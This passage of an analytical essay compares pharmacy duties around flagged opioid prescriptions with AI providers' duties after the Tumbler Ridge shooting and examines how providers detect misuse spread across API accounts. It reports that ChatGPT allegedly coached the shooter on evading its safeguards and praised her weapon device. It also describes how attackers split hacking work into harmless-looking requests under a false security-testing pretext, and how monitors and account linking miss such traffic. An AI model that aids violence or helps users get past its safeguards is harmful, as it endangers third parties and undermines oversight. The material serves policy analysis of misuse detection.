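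In *Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score*, Wang, Snell and colleagues tested part of Oliva's argument on California's prescription records from 2010 to 2022. They looked at two important inputs to the score: having three or more prescribers, and having prescriptions that overlap by more than a week. Both were more common in neighborhoods with more residents who were older, poorer, less educated or disabled, as Oliva's argument would predict. The results on race were mixed. Multiple prescribers were more common in areas with more white, Hispanic, Native and Pacific Islander residents, but overlapping prescriptions were less common in areas with more Asian and Hispanic residents.

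These differences show who has the flagged features, but they don't prove that the flags are wrong. Disabled people have more pain and see more doctors, and some may also have a higher risk of overdose. To find false positives, researchers would need to know which flagged patients later came to harm, but the study compared neighborhoods rather than individual outcomes.

Pendo and Oliva (2024) propose challenging the scores under the same federal disability laws that Fuog and Smith relied on. A patient would probably have to overcome the obstacle that stopped Smith by showing that a high score is closely linked to disability, which is hard to do while the company keeps the details of its model private.

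### The vendor's reply

The company responds that no one should refuse a patient because of a score. Bamboo Health states that the Overdose Risk Score shows how a patient's record compares with those of people who died of an overdose, and does not predict whether that patient will die of one. It says a professional has to review the score in light of the patient's medical history. A NarxCare help page describes the scores as "indicators to guide further review" and warns that quite different patterns can produce the same number. Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, an information sheet on the Florida health department's website, tells providers to always check the actual records and discuss any concern with the patient before changing treatment.

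If pharmacists followed this advice, they would treat the score like any other red flag, and a false positive would lead only to a short conversation with the patient. But McElfresh and colleagues found that while the company's marketing described the scores as a way of raising awareness, its user guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges. They also cite research in which some doctors used prescription records to refuse treatment or dismiss patients from their practice. A pharmacist under pressure has the same reason to refuse a patient over a high score, without asking further, as over a long distance traveled.

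The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could require more evidence. Wang and colleagues note that software that calculates a patient's risk of a condition counts as a device function under FDA guidance. But NarxCare has avoided the review that the FDA requires before many devices can be sold.

### Harm after the supply stops

In its letter to pharmacists, Accurate Clinic says that "forced tapering" has been linked to 69% more overdoses and 130% more mental health crises. These figures match a 2021 study by Agnoli and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* of about 114,000 American patients on stable, high opioid doses. After doctors reduced the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among similar patients whose dose stayed the same. The rates for mental health crises were 7.6 and 3.3.

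The study is less direct evidence than the letter implies. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which reductions patients had agreed to, and doctors may have reduced doses because they already saw signs of trouble. The study also covered doctors' decisions, not pharmacy refusals. But a patient whom several pharmacies refuse loses the whole dose at once, which is more abrupt than a taper. Varisco and colleagues report that interrupting buprenorphine for even two weeks or less raises the risk of death.

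Losing a prescriber can be dangerous too. Soliman found extra heroin deaths after federal action against doctors. Some of those who died had probably been buying pills for misuse, and others may have been the doctors' ordinary patients, but death records don't distinguish between the two groups.

### Corrections by the agencies

Federal agencies began to respond in 2019. On April 9 the FDA warned that patients whose doctors had suddenly stopped or sharply reduced their opioids had suffered withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide, and it required new advice on drug labels. On April 24 the CDC said that policies with hard limits conflicted with its guideline, which recommended assessing each patient individually. In 2022 the CDC replaced the guideline, removed the dose and duration figures from the main recommendations, and warned against treating the recommendations as inflexible rules.

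In January 2023 the DEA clarified that federal law sets no numerical limit on the controlled drugs a pharmacy may order or dispense. The statement was accurate, but it did not change the distributors' thresholds, which came from a settlement with the states. The experts whom Varisco and colleagues consulted still wanted specific DEA guidance on buprenorphine orders.

None of these statements added consequences for a pharmacist who wrongly refused a prescription, or protected one who wrongly filled a prescription after honest inquiry. Three years after the CDC's warning, Fuog was still in court over the limits she said CVS had taken from the 2016 guideline. In 2025 the caller in Fresno was still hearing that pharmacies would take new Medi-Cal patients, but "not for pain medication."

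## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack: a provider that noticed

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from British Columbia, after its systems flagged her for possible violence. It did not tell the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

The pharmacies and suppliers in the opioid cases mostly ignored red flags and kept selling. OpenAI noticed the flag and stopped serving the account, so much of the dispute is about reporting. The *Holiday CVS* test did not require a pharmacist to report, only to refuse the prescription.

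### The account that OpenAI closed

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, sixteen days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning," the company's threshold for a referral.

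OpenAI has admitted this much. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) adds that the system scans for misuse, including use that may further violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, and that employees debated calling the police but decided against it. O'Leary's letter mentions the decision but not the debate.

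According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, OpenAI said it was cautious because "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived at their door unannounced.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off OpenAI's service. She opened a second account, and the company's system for recognizing returning banned users missed it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered this account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. This suggests that OpenAI already had information linking the account to her but had not connected it with the ban. A provider that only bans people depends heavily on recognizing them when they return.

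### The attack and the lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Police said she injured about 25 others.

The first lawsuit to name OpenAI was filed in March in British Columbia's Supreme Court. Cia Edmonds sued after Van Rootselaar shot Edmonds's daughter, Maya Gebala, in the head and neck, according to Patriquin's *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (2026). In April, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in San Francisco's federal court on September 2. They accuse the company's executives of putting its public image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image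 ahead of safety* (2026).

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued OpenAI too.

The victims and families allege that OpenAI was negligent and that it aided and abetted the shooting. The second claim depends largely on what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards, praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made as "super cute" and later suggested improvements. If this is accurate, OpenAI saw a threat and also provided help, which would make it more like a pharmacy that filled the prescription than one that refused it.

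### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI first tried to move the suits to Canada. It argued that the police, school officials and mental health providers who could testify about the causes of the attack are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot subpoena them (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). Moving them could affect the law as well as the evidence, because the best-known precedent on warning potential victims comes from California, and Canadian courts don't have to follow it.

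*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported dozens of motions to dismiss by September 18. A less redacted version of OpenAI's arguments became public on December 7. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) describe the main disagreements.

| Issue | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's answer |
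|---|---|---|
| Calling the police | OpenAI should have reported her in June 2025 | No law required it to, and it is not in the position of a psychotherapist |
| ChatGPT's answers | They helped and encouraged her | Plaintiffs quote selectively; ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times |
| Updates in fall 2025 | They made violent content easier to get | She complained about the new version, said she would use other AI tools, and cut her use by more than 90% |

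The 1,800 refusals help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, although a few harmful answers could matter more than all of them. They help less on the question of what the company knew, because each refusal is potentially a red flag in OpenAI's records. But a model can refuse without any employee learning of it, so the plaintiffs may face the problem of pooled knowledge that arose with pharmacy chains, unless they can show that reviewers saw the pattern. The number of refusals after the June ban also matters, because refusals after that date would show that a banned user was still making violent requests.

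The fall in her use of ChatGPT supports OpenAI's account of the updates. It does not show that she gave up her plans, and she may have taken them to another company.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the federal cases in California, had apparently not ruled on dismissal by December 8. In her latest decision, on December 3, she refused to seal the chat logs as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In seeking to keep the logs sealed, OpenAI had cited the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI had also cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts disclosure of electronic communications, but had not shown that the law covers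 ChatGPT.

OpenAI is defending a similar case in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known what Van Rootselaar planned, because its employees had read Van Rootselaar's conversations.

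### OpenAI's new rule for calling the police

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria, with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. The new criteria can cover a user who may be about to commit violence but has not discussed the target, means or timing. Mental health and behavior experts also help assess difficult cases. She wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. Altman later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

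O'Leary's assurance is weak evidence of how the rule works, because she already knew what the user had gone on to do. A better test would be how many other accounts the rule flags, and how many of those users were dangerous. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems, but it included no figures in its letter.

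O'Leary dated the changes to the "past several months," so at least some of them probably came before the attack. If the looser criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. That review would take work, but there must be far fewer banned accounts than active ones, and reviewers had already found a violation in each case.

The plaintiffs might use the new criteria as evidence of what reasonable care required. American courts generally don't accept a safety improvement made after an injury as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage improvements. This rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury, so whether it protects OpenAI depends partly on when each change took effect.

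### Canada's response

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. Cheng reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited the shooting when he announced it. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would require a chatbot to "immediately interrupt its interaction" when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment.

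An interruption might not have changed much in Tumbler Ridge. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had recommended professional help more than 500 times. An interruption is more forceful, but the user can still ignore it.

The bill would require companies to disclose the criteria they use, if any, for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and how many notifications they made, according to Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor who had argued against mandatory reports. It does not require companies to call the police. These disclosures would let outsiders compare OpenAI's rule with those of its competitors, which they could not do in June 2025. A company without criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

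British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Critics on the other side expect companies to report more than the bill requires. An opinion article in The Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor conversations and disclose them to the police.

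The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons had debated it for three days by the autumn, and Geist noted that committee hearings were still to come. Department of Justice Canada's statement *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill may affect.

### A therapist's duty to protect

American law does not usually require one person to prevent another's crime, but a special relationship can create such a duty. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) applies to chatbots.

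Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined, and they told the campus police orally and in writing. The officers found Poddar rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. He later killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family, and her parents sued.

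The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect any likely victims who can reasonably be identified. California law now allows a therapist to meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that allow therapists to give warnings without requiring them to, and four that recognize no such duty.

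OpenAI did not have a therapist's relationship with Van Rootselaar. A therapist has training, a limited number of patients and a professional responsibility for each of them, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its employees will never meet most of them. Lior argues that the duty suits an AI company better in one respect, because a therapist who gives a warning must break a professional promise of confidentiality, and AI companies have made no promise as strict. This removes an objection to the duty, but AI companies still lack the relationship that created it in *Tarasoff*.

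The better argument is that OpenAI had specific knowledge about one person, much as a therapist does. Its employees read the conversations, considered whether the user was dangerous enough to report, and banned her. Lior calls the case "relatively straightforward" for this reason. A court could still hold that knowledge alone does not create a legal duty to report, since a neighbor who overhears a threat usually has none.

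The apparent lack of a named victim is a bigger obstacle. Poddar's doctors knew whom he wanted to kill, whereas reports about the June 2025 conversations mention scenes of gun violence but no named target. OpenAI argues that the therapist's duty applies only to a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person." Some later courts have required a close link between the risk and a particular victim, while others have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's new referral criteria do not require a target, so the company now promises to report some users whom it could ignore under a strict reading of *Tarasoff*.

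The plaintiffs would also have to show that OpenAI should have recognized the danger. Its reviewers concluded that they had found no imminent planning, so the plaintiffs would have to rely on the "should determine" half of the *Tarasoff* standard, which resembles the reason-to-know standard that the Fifth Circuit rejected for pharmacists. Courts can judge a pharmacist against other pharmacists, but reviewers of chatbot conversations have no established professional practice. Lior points out that even trained psychotherapists find violence hard to predict.

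Finally, a report has to make a difference. The police in *Tarasoff* knew about Poddar and let him go. A Canadian officer who received a report in June 2025 might have done the same, or might have started an inquiry that uncovered more. Helson doubted for some time that better monitoring by Albertsons would have prevented overdoses, and a judge could similarly doubt that a call eight months before the attack would have prevented it.

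### What pharmacists owe their customers

Pharmacists have duties under state negligence law that do not depend on a threat of violence. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it up at an "unreasonably faster rate" than the doctor prescribed. One early refill may mean little, but the fifth in two months is part of a pattern that the pharmacy can see in its own records.

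*Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores*, decided by the Illinois Supreme Court in 2002, concerned a single prescription. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and related painkillers, and Wal-Mart had recorded this in its computer. When she brought in a prescription for a related painkiller, the computer raised an alert. The pharmacist overrode it without calling the doctor or warning her, and she had an allergic reaction.

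The court weighed how foreseeable and likely the injury was, how heavy a burden the duty would impose, and the consequences of imposing it. It concluded that a pharmacy with this kind of information about a particular patient has a narrow duty to warn the patient or tell the doctor. The burden was "minimal" because a telephone call was enough. Wal-Mart only had to use what Happel had already told it, not investigate her medical history.

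OpenAI's position in June 2025 was similar in that its system had raised an alert, its staff had looked at it, and the company already had the information. Calling the police would also have taken little effort, although it could have far more serious consequences for the user than a call to a doctor.

But these duties protect the pharmacy's own customer. McLaughlin and Happel both sued over their own injuries. The people killed in Tumbler Ridge were not OpenAI's customers, at least in the sense that matters to these claims. In *Sanchez v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), a state task force had warned pharmacies about a woman's drug use, and she later hit two men with her car while under the influence. The Nevada Supreme Court held that the pharmacies owed no duty to these unidentified third parties.

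The pharmacy cases are therefore a better analogy when users harm themselves. Lior describes *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit filed in March 2026 by the father of a man who killed himself after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. If this is true, the account's record resembles that of a pharmacy customer whose repeated early refills nobody stopped.

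### Carrying the pharmacist's duties over to chatbots

A 2026 proposal in American legal scholarship would apply these pharmacy duties to chatbots that give advice about drugs. Its main example is Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California. In May 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether the sedative Xanax would help with nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and then suggested a dose. He died hours later. According to chat logs his mother reviewed, ChatGPT had gone from refusing to giving specific advice over eighteen months. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

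Under the proposal, a chatbot must act on dangerous facts already in a conversation, as Wal-Mart should have done with Happel's allergy. It must also recognize a risk that grows during a continuing relationship, as the pharmacist in *Hooks* should have done. A third duty comes from *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), in which the highest court in Massachusetts considered a leaflet that left out a serious side effect. A pharmacy that chooses to give warnings must give complete ones, because a partial warning can mislead a patient about what is safe. ChatGPT's answer to Nelson had the same fault. It would have done better to refuse to name a dose, explain why nausea might be a sign of danger, and direct him to poison control.

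The proposal rejects two easier ways for companies to protect themselves. One is to record and monitor everything as evidence for a later lawsuit. But storing health questions also creates legal risks. GoodRx, a prescription discount company, paid $1.5 million in 2023 after federal regulators accused it of sharing users' health data with advertisers. Keeping records could also drive away people who use illegal drugs, who may turn to a chatbot because they don't want a doctor to keep a record.

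The other is to refuse every question about risky drugs. A person who has already decided to take a drug will then probably ask friends or an online forum, whose answers may be worse. This resembles the harm to patients whose pharmacists refused them, but there is little evidence about chatbots. Nobody has published a study of how often leading chatbots refuse such questions or what users do after a refusal.

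The duty to use information already held is the most useful part for an API provider because it requires no new surveillance. The duty to recognize patterns is harder to reconcile with the proposal's advice to keep as little data as possible. The pharmacist in *Hooks* could see the early refills because pharmacies keep records. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days could not compare a user's questions in May with those from the previous winter. It could preserve the pattern with much less data by keeping a short note of each serious flag instead of the conversation.

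A duty limited to one relationship would also miss Van Rootselaar's second account, unless OpenAI could tell that both accounts belonged to her.

### False reports and lost confidences

Most people who write about violence to a chatbot will not attack anyone. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning serious violence, and a screening system catches 450 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 50,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These numbers are invented, but any system that screens so many people for something this rare has the same problem.

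Human review removes many false positives, but a reviewer sees only text, and a novelist's murder scene can look much like a plan. A mistaken report also does more harm than a mistaken refusal, because police may question a teenager or search a family's home, and the conversation becomes part of a police file.

The law could easily make this worse. If a company can lose a lawsuit for failing to report a user but not for reporting a harmless one, it has the same incentive to over-report that pharmacists had to refuse too many prescriptions. Geist recalls that critics in Canada raised this objection in 2021 to a government proposal for active monitoring and rapid reports to the police.

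Defenders of a duty can reply that a flag should lead to an inquiry before any police report. Florida's pharmacy board similarly required pharmacists to contact the patient and the prescriber before refusing a prescription. An AI company has no prescriber to call, but it could ask the user about the conversation or offer contact with a trained person. Lior suggests that chatbot users might name an emergency contact in advance, mainly for cases of self-harm. This would carry risks for a user whose family is the source of the trouble or, like Van Rootselaar's, its target.

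After *Tarasoff*, therapists worried that a broad duty would stop patients from confiding in them. The problem could be greater for chatbots, since people use them partly because no human seems to be listening. Someone who might have been talked out of an attack could decide to say nothing. Most states still adopted some version of the therapist's duty, which suggests that legislators and judges did not find the objection decisive, but this is not evidence of how patients behave.

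Published criteria would reduce this harm by telling users what the company will report. Users may also have less legal privacy now than they assume, as Corley's decision on the chat logs suggests. But their behavior depends on how private they believe the conversation is, so greater openness about police reports could drive some of them away. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also criticizes reporting rules because they only take effect once harm is close. It would put more effort into designing the chatbot and assessing risks before release.

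### Liability for noticing

Without OpenAI's own safety work (the automated flag, the human review and the ban), the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case that the company knew about Van Rootselaar. A competitor that never looked at its users' conversations could say, as OpenAI says about the Florida shooter, that it could not have known. A duty that applies only to companies that notice threats therefore gives them a reason to monitor conversations less.

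Lior raises this problem and replies that courts would probably not excuse willful blindness, because there is clear evidence that chatbots can be involved in serious harm. This is only partly convincing. Under *Global-Tech*, willful blindness requires actual suspicion, and a company that switches off its filters may know that some users are dangerous without suspecting any one of them. The doctrine would cover a reviewer who saw the flag on Van Rootselaar's account and chose not to open it, but probably not a company that never built a system to flag accounts.

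Companies have other reasons to monitor. OpenAI needs to enforce its own usage policy, and a public scandal can hurt a company even when no court finds it liable. These pressures may be enough to make a large company with a famous product monitor its users, but a small provider that sells access cheaply has less to lose.

A negligence standard based on what a reasonable company should have discovered would close more of the gap, but a jury would then judge the company's monitoring after a tragedy. The alternative is a separate duty to monitor, like the one drug suppliers have. Bill C-34 partly does this, since a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who announces a killing unless its software recognizes the announcement. The company would still decide what to do after the interruption, including whether to call the police.

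## Misuse spread over many API accounts: what a provider can detect

OpenAI failed to connect one banned user with her second account. Some organizations use thousands of accounts at once, so each account carries only a small part of the suspicious traffic. Much of the public evidence on how a provider finds such groups of accounts comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which publishes reports on misuse it has stopped. These reports cover only what the company caught, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

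### A hacking campaign in small pieces

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

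People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate by themselves. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Such firms do look for weaknesses in networks, so a reviewer who saw only one request would have had little reason to object.

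The operators went unnoticed at first, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The traffic also showed that the operation was mostly automated. At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. It also sent Claude much more data than it got back as text, which suggested that Claude was analyzing stolen files. Many honest API customers also send automated traffic, so speed alone would have been weak evidence of misuse.

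Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified organizations the group had attacked, and worked with the authorities. It later improved its filters for hacking requests and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the hackers went unnoticed.

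### Thousands of accounts with one owner

Other campaigns used Claude to train competing models. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access.

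Distillation is a less clear case of harm than hacking because it most directly hurts Anthropic itself. The company argues that the copied models also endanger the public because they are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument and also cites the campaigns in support of limits on chip exports to China. But the campaigns are useful evidence of how a provider links accounts.

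A single request in these campaigns could look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. It became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and metadata (information about a request other than its text). It used metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek and found that metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation.

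Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign still reached more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much larger campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Between May and July 2026, they obtained more than 151 million exchanges with Claude. They added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from people's homes. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group.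 In February, Anthropic had already announced tools for detecting coordinated accounts, but they did not prevent a campaign of this size.

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of up to about 850 per account, which is a lot for one person but not for a company's software. In a separate operation, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Any volume limit low enough to catch those accounts would also flag a large share of ordinary customers. Masters' order software had a related weakness because it compared each pharmacy only with its own earlier orders.

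Anthropic now tries to trace a network of accounts to the organization behind it and act against all of it, instead of banning accounts one by one. This takes more work, because one proxy network can serve several organizations. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

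### Six ways to look for misuse

Providers can combine several kinds of monitoring, which differ mainly in how much each one covers.

| Method | What the provider examines | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a single exchange | One request and its answer | An openly dangerous question | Misses harmful work that someone has split into harmless-looking requests |
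| Session review | A whole conversation, or a summary of it | A purpose that emerges over several requests | Misses work divided among conversations or accounts |
| Account linking | Payment methods, internet addresses, repeated wording | Many accounts under one owner | Fails if the owner keeps every account's details separate |
| Volume and timing | Usage and billing records | Automation and coordinated bursts | Flags busy honest customers and misses thinly spread traffic |
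| Identity check | Proof of who the account holder is | False accounts and resellers | Shows who someone is, not what they intend |
| Verified access | The requester's identity, institution and work | Whether there is a legitimate reason for risky requests | Excludes honest people who can't prove their status |

A classifier is software that sorts items into categories, here harmful and harmless. It can block an answer while the model is still writing it. Session review and account linking usually need more evidence, so they may identify a misuser only after the model has helped.

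Ansari rates 15 of 20 methods for governing deployed AI models as commercially available, although their reliability varies greatly. For this rating, Ansari assumes that the company serving the model cooperates and that the user has low or moderate abilities, but the hacking group and the distillers were more capable.

### Published error rates

The lowest published false-positive figures are for classifiers that cover narrow subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A low-compute detector monitors the model's internal activity as it writes each answer. If the detector's score is high, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the combined score determines whether the filter stops the answer.

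Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The detector sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure is an upper limit on false positives, since some of those refusals would presumably have been correct. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

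People made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system over an estimated 1,736 hours to test how much it missed. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. This is strong evidence that the filter is hard to defeat, but it does not measure the share of harmful requests the filter would catch. It is also not evidence about hacking or fraud, which the filter does not cover.

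Requests that split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts are harder to judge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on conversations containing such requests, allowing each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each of the model's messages separately caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read everything up to the current message caught 96%. A third monitor picked out the relevant passages and then scored them, which is similar to working from a summary, and caught 93%.

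The monitors were much worse at timing. Only 14% to 50% of the harmful conversations received their first flag after the model's first harmful step but before it completed the task. Most of the other flags came too early. An early flag does little damage if it only prompts a review, but it can interrupt honest work if it automatically blocks the user.

Most of the AI models tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the monitored model refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. A provider looking for dangerous users might still want them, since repeated refusals can be part of a pattern, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

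These results come from artificial conversations written mostly by one AI model. The harmless conversations were counterparts of the harmful ones, so the monitors might make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic. They might also miss more harmful conversations when someone is determined to fool them.

There is less evidence about the other methods. Anthropic's reports on the distillation campaigns give the number of false accounts, but not the number of honest customers it banned or delayed by mistake.

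### Holding back a model until the filters improve

A provider can also delay selling a model that its filters can't yet protect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that his company, Anthropic, was pausing the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse classifiers improve. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require," according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

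The statement gives no error rate for that standard, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fall short of it. The reasoning makes sense, because a misuse request that the classifiers miss does more damage when the model is more capable. But the pause also keeps the new models from honest customers, who far outnumber the misusers.

Strict filters on a new model may also send misusers to an older one. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. When Fable's strengthened safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the protections weaker. This resembles Donahoe's model, in which risky customers gather at the most lenient pharmacy, except that here a single provider's own products differed in leniency.

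### One hundred harmful accounts among ten million

Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts and that 100 of them are doing serious harm, a base rate of one in 100,000. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful accounts and 99,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. NarxCare's overdose scores have the same problem when pharmacists apply them to ordinary patients.

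Suppose a second check examines only the flagged accounts, and it correctly confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 86 harmful accounts and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged.

| Checks | Harmful accounts still flagged | Harmless accounts still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
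| Detector only | 95 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Detector and second check | About 86 | About 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Both, plus a third check as good as the second | About 77 | About 10 | 88% |

The improvement occurs because each independent check multiplies the odds that a flagged account is harmful by the check's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 99,999. The detector multiplies them by 95 and the second check by 90, which brings them to about 1 to 12, or one harmful account for every 12 harmless ones.

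The extra checks also save labor. If a person needs ten minutes to review an account, reviewing every account the detector flags would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Reviewing only the accounts still flagged after the second check would take about 180 hours. But the second check also clears nine or ten harmful accounts that the detector had caught, and a third would clear about nine more.

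How many false positives a provider can accept depends on what it does about the accounts it flags. Writing to twelve legitimate customers to ask them to explain their work may be reasonable if it also finds one serious misuser, but banning those twelve would be much worse, particularly for companies whose products depend on the API.

The calculation depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. Two content filters may both flag a security company because its staff write about malicious software. If the second check wrongly confirmed 30% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 30,000 harmless accounts would remain flagged, and fewer than one flag in 300 would be correct.

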